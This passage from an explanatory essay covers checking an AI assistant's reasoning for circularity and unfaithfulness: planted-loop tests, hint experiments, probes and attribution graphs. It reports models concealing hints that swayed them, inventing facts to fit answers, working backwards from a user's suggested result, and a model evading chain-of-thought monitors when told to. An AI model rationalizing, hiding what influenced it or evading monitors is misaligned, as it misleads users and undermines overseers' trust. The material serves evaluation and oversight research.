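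It seems better to ask the model small questions than to ask for a verdict on the whole argument. Such questions include whether two sentences make the same claim, whether certain premises support a conclusion, and where a given premise came from. A program can then combine the answers and look for unsupported claims. The experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues also suggests this approach, since GPT-4o caught far more of the steps that followed from a wrong premise when it saw only the relevant premises. But small questions only help if the extraction is good, and the model may well do the extraction too.

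### Planting loops to measure misses

The published tests cover mathematics and mostly older models, so a council that wants to rely on a checker should test it on the kind of text the council uses. The simplest way is to insert loops into samples of that text and count how many the checker finds.

1. Collect chains of claims that people have traced back to real measurements.
2. In half of them, remove the measurement and support the first claim with a rewording of the conclusion.
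3. Reword the other half just as heavily, but keep the measurement. Otherwise the checker could succeed by noticing which texts someone has edited.
4. Add some harmless loops, such as inductions, equivalence proofs and rechecked sums.
5. Have people read the altered texts, then mix them in with ordinary work so that the checker can't tell that it is a test.

The planted loops should vary in length and in how heavily the claims are reworded. A checker that finds every two-claim loop with nearly identical wording may miss most six-claim loops spread over ten pages.

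Reading the altered texts matters because a defective test makes the checker look worse or better than it is. If 5 in 100 planted loops aren't loops, a perfect checker will appear to miss 5%. Volunteers who reviewed a tenth of the altered solutions in the benchmark by Song and colleagues judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

The test should also include consistent loops, because a model can make the opposite mistake and call a circular argument contradictory. The rules for the two electronic signs that copy each other without a delay are circular but consistent. They would contradict each other only if one sign had to copy the second while the second had to display something different from the first. If the checker confuses circularity with contradiction, the council will look for a false statement when all the statements may be true and the argument lacks evidence.

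A checker that finds all of 100 planted loops may still miss some loops like them. A checker with miss rate p would find all 100 with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is just under 5% for p = 3%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. Ruling out miss rates above 1% would require a test with about 300 planted loops in which the checker missed none. If the checker misses one loop in 100, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 4.7%, and if it misses five, the limit is 10.2%.

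These limits apply only to loops like the planted ones. A language model that plants loops will tend to write the kind it would classify as circular, and a checker from the same family may detect those unusually easily. Including real circular arguments that people have found in the assistant's past work would help, even if there are only a dozen.

### How many alarms are right

A checker can miss few circular chains and still waste most of the time its users spend reviewing the chains it flags. Suppose that 2% of the assistant's chains are circular, and that the checker catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. For 1,000 chains, the results would be:

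| | Circular | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are right, or 27%. In a test set where half the chains contained planted loops, 95% of the same checker's alarms would have been right. The checker is no worse in use than in the test, but a larger share of its alarms are false because it checks many more sound chains for every circular one.

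The alarms are still useful. A person who reads the 67 flagged chains will find 18 of the 20 loops, while someone who reads 67 chains at random would expect to find one or two. But people who find nothing wrong in about three out of four flagged chains may stop reading them carefully, or a program may delete every flagged claim, including those in the 49 sound chains.

The result would be much worse with GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates on university proofs. Its pass rates imply that it rejected about 9% of the good proofs. At those rates, it would flag about 98 of the same 1,000 chains, but only 12 of those would be circular, and it would miss the other 8 of the 20 loops. Its error rates for circularity in plain prose might be higher or lower.

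Reducing false alarms usually raises the share of alarms that are right more than catching more loops does. If the checker caught every loop but wrongly flagged 5% of sound chains, 29% of its alarms would be right. If it caught only 90% of loops but wrongly flagged just 1% of sound chains, 65% would be right.

The council can also use the checker's error rates to estimate how many chains are circular without knowing which ones. If a is the share of all chains that the checker flags, c the share of circular chains it flags, and f the share of sound chains it flags, then the share of chains that are circular is (a − f) ÷ (c − f). In this case, it is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. But when circular chains are rare, a small error in f can change the estimate a lot. If f were 6% instead of 5%, the same 67 alarms would imply that only 0.8% of the chains were circular.

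A second checker can help separate real loops from false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 16 of the 18 real loops and only 2 or 3 of the 49 false alarms. Running the same model again would probably help much less.

### When the checker comes from the same family

Suppose the assistant's developer has the same model check its chains. The model passes 98% of them, and the developer announces that the assistant's reasoning is almost always sound. Nobody has planted any loops or read any of the chains. Philosophers call this form of argument bootstrapping.

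Jonathan Vogel gave the standard example in 2000. A driver has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. She sees that it reads "full" and therefore believes that the tank is full, so she concludes that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she infers from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable. But she has never looked in the tank, and a gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same record.

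Vogel meant the example as an objection to the theory that a reliable source can give someone knowledge even if they have no idea that it is reliable. On this theory, if the gauge works, the driver knows the tank is full each time the gauge reads full, and every later step of her reasoning seems legitimate. Yet she clearly hasn't learned that the gauge is reliable.

In 2002, Stewart Cohen argued that the problem extends to any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know the source is reliable. Requiring them to establish its reliability first would avoid the problem, but they could establish the reliability of their senses only by using those senses. The requirement therefore threatens to leave them with no knowledge.

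William Alston had already defended some arguments of this kind in 1986. If perception is reliable, and people can be justified in trusting it without first showing that it is, then their perceptions can justify the conclusion that perception is reliable. He accepted that a fortune-teller could defend a crystal ball with an argument of the same form, so the argument can't help anyone who wants to know which of the two to trust.

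The developer cannot rely much on Alston's defence. It is strongest where people have no other way to check a source, but here an engineer can read the chain. The defence also works only if the source is reliable, and the best grader in Gonzalez and colleagues' study approved more than a third of the flawed proofs it was given.

The evidence suggests that models show little favouritism towards their own family when grading proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues compared the scores that graders gave to their own family's proofs and to other proofs, adjusting for the quality of the proof and the strictness of the grader. The differences ranged from −0.014 to +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they call negligible.

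The results of Guo and colleagues show no strong favouritism either. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 59.0% of its own proofs, while DeepSeek-R1 passed 71.0% of them and Doubao 1.6 passed 79.0%. DeepSeek-R1 passed 56.5% of its own proofs, while Gemini passed 37.0% of them and Doubao passed 65.5%. DeepSeek-R1's pass rate was also between those of the other two checkers for nearly every other model's proofs.

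A bigger worry than favouritism is that a grader can give its family fair marks on average and still miss the particular mistakes the family makes. If the assistant writes a circular argument because it doesn't recognise a rewording, a checker built on the same model may miss it for the same reason. Suppose the checker catches 90% of the loops people plant but only 40% of the loops the assistant writes. The council would then miss 12 of the 20 loops in its 1,000 chains, rather than the 2 it expected from the test.

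There is some direct evidence that models are poor at judging whether their own work is correct. Guo and colleagues told three models to draft a proof, check the logic of every step, correct any mistakes, and repeat until they considered the proof free of errors. The table shows the percentage of proofs that Gemini then judged completely correct.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to check and correct |
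|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.0 | 36.0 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| o4-mini | 21.0 | 24.5 |

Even after this, Gemini found errors in at least 64% of each model's proofs. Some models may not have followed the instructions fully, Gemini graded strictly, and the models date from 2025. Still, a model's statement that it had checked its proof was very weak evidence here that the proof was correct.

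Adding a second checker from another company helps only if the two make different mistakes. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs and DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6%. About 15% would get past both if their mistakes were independent, and 38% if they made the same mistakes. The real figure is probably in between, because graders from different companies are trained on much of the same text, and a well-presented proof could mislead both.

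Planting loops in the chains can show whether two particular checkers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each checker misses 10 of 100 planted loops. If their mistakes are independent, they should both miss about one loop. If they both miss eight, the second checker catches only two of the ten loops the first one missed, so it adds little even if it comes from a different company.

The developer also needs people to read chains that the checker has passed. This takes a lot of reading when loops are rare. In the example above, only 2 of the 933 passed chains are circular, so a person who read 50 of them at random would have about a 10% chance of finding one. Someone who read 300 and found no loops could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%, which is not much better than the 2% the council started with. Most of the evidence about misses will therefore have to come from planted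 loops, and the random sample is mainly for finding kinds of circularity that nobody thought to plant.

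## Comparing the written reasons with what the model computed

A language model can settle on an answer, write a reason because it fits that answer, and then offer the reason as support. The answer's influence on the reason happens inside the model, so even a carefully extracted graph of the written reasons shows only the link from the reason to the answer and contains no cycle.

Suppose the council's request mentions that the mayor wants a wider bridge. The assistant first settles on the conclusion that the bridge is too narrow, then writes that the lanes are 2.6 metres wide when lorries need 3. A checker would record the lane width as a premise and "the bridge is too narrow" as the conclusion. But if the assistant wrote 2.6 because a narrow lane would support that conclusion, the figure depends on the claim it is supposed to support.

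### How a reason was found and whether it holds

A mathematician may guess a theorem years before she can prove it. She looks for a proof because of her guess, and she discards every attempt that doesn't arrive at the theorem. The finished proof still isn't circular, because someone who doubts the theorem can check each step without relying on her guess. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, which is how someone reached an idea, from the context of justification, which is the grounds for accepting it.

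If the 2.6-metre figure came from a survey, the reason holds even if the assistant looked for it only because of the mayor. The reasoning is circular when the answer is the only ground for accepting the figure. A checker can often tell which is true by asking for the survey, without knowing how the model works.

Some reasons aren't based on a survey. If the assistant writes that widening the bridge "seems the safer option on balance", the council can only ask how the assistant reached that judgement. True reasons can also mislead. Suppose the council's files contain 40 relevant facts about the bridge, and 10 of them suggest that it is too narrow. The assistant could list five true reasons for either answer, so five true reasons for widening don't show which answer the 40 facts support overall.

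The council could ask a fresh run of the assistant for the strongest facts on both sides and leave the conclusion out of the prompt. Telling the assistant to ignore the conclusion may increase its influence. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) examines models that receive a question with its answer and have to write the reasoning in between. Attempts to suppress the answer's influence strengthened it.

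*Faithfulness* is the degree to which written reasons match what caused the model's answer. A reason can be good even if it didn't cause the answer, and a model can faithfully report bad reasoning, such as choosing an answer because the user suggested it. The tests below are therefore most useful for showing which reasons need outside support before anyone relies on them.

### Planting a hint

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test whether its written reasons leave out something that influenced its answer. The tester asks a question with and without a hint that favours one answer. If the hint changes the answer but the written reasons don't mention it, they can't be a full account of why the answer changed.

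In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. One kind invited the model to agree with the user (sycophancy), and another exploited the way a grader would mark the answer. A hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. The share of those runs in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, it was 53.9% for sycophancy hints and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

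A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a council that read only the finished report would probably see no mention of the mayor.

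These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's rate for one kind of hint may also be a poor guide to its rate for another. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

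The test's main weakness is that it covers only the influences testers thought to plant. A model that acknowledged every hint could still invent reasons for an answer that came from its training. Reading a model's reasoning may also be becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to try.

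### Asking the question both ways round

A tester can also look for invented reasons without planting anything. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" They removed pairs in which the same answer to both questions could be right, asked each question ten times, and compared the reasons.

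In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, writing that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, this time writing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In 200 runs of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each argument looks plausible alone, but no single rule about geography produces both answers.

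Arcuschin and colleagues used strict criteria to separate such cases from ordinary mistakes. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions also had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points, in the direction of the wrong answer to the question it did worse on. GPT-4o mini met these criteria on 13.49% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. The rates were much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short allowance for reasoning.

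The models often changed the facts to suit the answer, for example by giving one film two different release dates. More reasoning didn't always help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was allowed to reason for much longer, it sometimes made up grounds for a yes or no on questions it had declined to answer with less reasoning.

The wording of a question may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then produce the answer in the ordinary way. Arcuschin and colleagues say they haven't established whether the facts or the answer came first. They favour the explanation that the model invented its reasons, partly because the changes are systematic and partly because the model's internal state already shows some of the bias before the reasoning begins. That seems plausible, but the difference may not matter much for a checker, because a release date that depends on the order of the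 question is a poor starting point on either explanation.

The test can't show that a model's written reasons match what it computed, because a model that gives consistent answers may have invented its reasons consistently. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The council could still easily use the test by asking in separate runs whether the traffic exceeds the bridge's capacity and whether the capacity exceeds the traffic, then checking whether the figures stay the same.

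### Changing a step and running the model again

A tester who can restart a model from the middle of its reasoning can measure how much each sentence affects the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) stop the model just before a sentence, have it continue 100 times, and compare the answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. They use only the continuations that replace the sentence with one of clearly different meaning, since a rewording would not show the sentence's effect.

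The measure of a sentence's importance is the sum, over all answers, of p × ln(p/q), where p is an answer's share of the continuations without the sentence and q is its share with the sentence. Suppose 90 of 100 continuations conclude that the bridge is too narrow when the text includes the lane width, but only 50 do when another sentence replaces it. The importance of the lane width is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. If the numbers were 90 and 88, the importance would be about 0.002, and the lane width would have made almost no difference.

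Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 solutions of hard mathematics problems, all by one 14-billion-parameter model. Sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. But the checker's extracted graph consists mainly of facts and calculations. A sentence like "let me show that the bridge is too narrow" supports nothing in that graph, even though it may determine everything that follows.

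The same method can estimate the effect of one sentence on another. The tester estimates the chance that the later sentence appears when the earlier one is kept, then subtracts the chance that it appears when the earlier one is replaced. If stating the conclusion makes the 2.6-metre figure much more likely to appear, but removing the figure doesn't change the conclusion, the model probably derived the reason from the answer. This test comes closer than any other text-only test to exposing hidden circularity directly.

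The estimates are still rough. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results of the two methods had an average correlation of only 0.20, though the researchers consider this substantial given the noise. Generating the continuations also takes a lot of computation. An average solution had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so testing every sentence would take about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if each was as long as the text it replaced.

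A simpler test deletes or corrupts the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried both on five small models with four sets of yes-or-no questions. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. When they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the answer often changed, and for questions about anachronisms it changed more than half the time in every model. These models didn't need the reasoning to answer, but they would still follow a misleading version. Whether the reasoning appears to matter can therefore depend on which of the two changes a tester makes.

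The LessWrong post *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes a similar experiment by Gao (2023), who changed a number in the middle of arithmetic solutions by up to 3 and found that some GPT models still reached the right answer. The post also cites the blogger nostalgebraist, who argues that an answer's dependence on the written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. Such dependence isn't necessary for good support either. In the bridge example, if the counter's log and a hand count each justify the traffic figure, deleting one of them doesn't change the answer, although both are sound reasons.

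### Reading the answer before the reasons

Resampling can't remove an answer that the model hasn't written yet. Someone with access to the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes) can look for the answer there with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict something from them.

Cox and colleagues used a probe to predict each model's yes-or-no answer at the last point before the reasoning began. The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random case where the model answered yes above a random case where the model answered no, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored at least 0.988 on anachronisms and 0.993 on social judgements in all five models. On logical deductions, where written reasoning improved accuracy most, it scored between 0.69 and 0.88. So the models seem to have worked out more of the answer in writing when the question needed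 it.

A probe might detect something that only correlates with the answer. To test this, Cox and colleagues added the probe's "yes" or "no" pattern to the activations while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and in most cases it reversed the answer much more often than a random pattern of the same size did. In one example, the model then wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support its new answer. In other cases, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

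The experiment produced the hidden loop on purpose, and an ordinary check of the text could still have caught it. The claim about Messi would have shown up as a starting point with no source, and a true premise that didn't support the conclusion would have shown up as a bad link. The result may not apply to reasoning models, because when Cox and colleagues tried one, neither kind of pattern reversed many answers.

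*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, it compared a probe's prediction of the final answer with that of a second model that could read only the text so far. On MMLU, whose questions mostly need recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, and the second model caught up later. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, both started near chance.

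The difference in how fast the two predictions improved, where 0 means they improved together, was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning probably came after the answer even on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions. Passages where a model seemed to change its mind occurred almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift, which suggests that most of them reflected a real change in what the model computed.

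Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a model's answer often becomes fixed in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping the models at that point shortened their reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance. A checker shouldn't automatically reject the later steps, because other people may need them, just as they need a proof that a mathematician writes out after she is sure of the theorem.

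Probes can also detect the influence of a hint. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect when a model had shifted to the hinted answer and justified it without mentioning the hint. A probe used before the model began reasoning did as well as a language model that read the full reasoning, and a probe used afterwards did better. The researchers trained these probes on examples where they knew about the hint. The council would have no such examples for influences it doesn't suspect, and it can't see the activations of most commercial models.

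### Tracing the computation

A probe can show that the answer was present early but not how the model used it. An *attribution graph* is meant to show the steps the model took. The researcher replaces parts of the model with a substitute that does nearly the same calculations using features that people can often interpret, such as "divide by 5". The graph links the words of the prompt, the active features and the next word. The strength of each link is the activity of the first item multiplied by its effect on the second.

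In a 2025 case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, worked backwards from a user's answer. The user asked it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and said they had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to get 4. In an attribution graph of the model's computation, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved the model away from 0.8, and changing the user's answer changed the result to match.

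The written reasons use 0.8 to support the answer 4, but the model derived 0.8 from 4 and had no other support for it. With the angle in radians, the cosine is actually about 0.755. If the user had suggested 3.78, working backwards would have given 0.756, which is very nearly right. A calculator would then have confirmed the model's reason, even though the model had found it in the same bad way.

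When the same model was asked for the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the root of 64, and a wrong suggestion from the user didn't change its final answer. However, these are single prompts, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find. The graphs describe the substitute as well as the model and may miss some computations. They also didn't show why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

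Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, or CRV, turns attribution graphs into an automatic check. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built it for Llama 3.1 8B in four stages:

1. Replace one type of component in each layer of the model with an interpretable substitute.
2. Draw an attribution graph for each step of the written reasoning.
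3. Describe each graph by a list of numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they connect.
4. Train a classifier to predict from those numbers whether the step is correct.

The table compares CRV with the best of the other methods on each task. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last column shows how many correct steps CRV would wrongly flag if it had to catch 95% of the incorrect ones.

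| Task | Best other method | CRV | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 58.8 | 75.9 | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 76.5 | 92.5 | 37.1% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 62.6 | 70.2 | 79.6% |

CRV is clearly better than the alternatives, but on two of the three tasks it would flag most of the correct steps as errors. It also transfers poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on the word problems, and one trained on the word problems scored 45.8 on true-or-false expressions, which is worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues say it takes too much computation for routine use and present it as a scientific instrument.

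When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. CRV flagged the step, and the graph showed that a feature for multiplication was strongly active. When the researchers switched that feature off, the model added 7 to 14 first and reached the right answer, 147.

CRV's main limitation for checking circularity is that it predicts whether a step is correct, not whether it is circular. The cosine of 0.8 is wrong, so CRV might have flagged it. But a value of 0.756, obtained by working backwards from 3.78, would be close enough in many problems that even a perfect test of correctness would not flag it.

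*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a program designed to measure faithfulness itself. It traces only the most informative words in each sentence, so it needs roughly half as much memory as CRV. It builds one graph of the reasoning from these traces and another from the model's representation of the written sentences. It then matches the two graphs and adds up the differences between their sentences and between their links. A large total suggests that the written reasoning departs from the computation.

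On four sets of reasoning texts by Llama 3.1 8B, CIE-Scorer agreed with human labels in 69% to 78% of cases. A language model that judged the text alone agreed in 53% to 74%. CRV agreed in 68% and 63% on two of the sets and ran out of memory on the others. But the people who labelled the texts relied on visible signs of unfaithfulness and couldn't see the computation. The scores therefore measure how closely CIE-Scorer matches careful readers, who may miss well-hidden unfaithfulness.

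CIE-Scorer also links each sentence only to later ones, so its graphs, like those extracted from text, can't contain a cycle. It might report a mismatch when the conclusion produced the premise, but it wouldn't show the loop.

### Endless repetition

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a benchmark for endless repetition, which they call circular reasoning. It has 700 tasks, 100 each of seven kinds that tend to cause repetition, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each of some of the models got stuck repeating digits or statements.

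| Model | Digits | Statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0 | 36.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 4.3 | 30.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.7 | 8.7 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 17.9 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 4.4 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

Repeated digits occurred in every kind of model, while repeated statements were mostly a problem for reasoning models with public weights. Model size made no clear difference. The rates were much lower on ordinary competition problems, and none exceeded 10%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

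Duan and colleagues also found that meaning starts to repeat before wording does. They averaged the activations for each sentence, sorted the sentences into 200 clusters and tracked the model's path from one cluster to the next. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the path settled into a cycle while the sentences still used different words, and the model began to repeat itself word for word later. They use such shifts in the activations to predict repetition early.

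A program that detects when a model is stuck repeating itself doesn't detect circular support. The argument from the narrow bridge to the queues, to the late drivers and back to the bridge is circular, but it takes five different sentences and then stops, so the model never gets stuck. A model that keeps writing "wait, let me check that again" is stuck, but it may not have offered any claim as support for another. Repetition can also be correct, as when long division of 1 by 7 repeats the digits 142857 forever.

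The clusters might still help a checker decide which claims to merge. The first and last steps of the five-step bridge argument share almost no words, but their activations might fall into the same cluster. A checker with access to the activations could then flag the two steps as a pair to consider merging.
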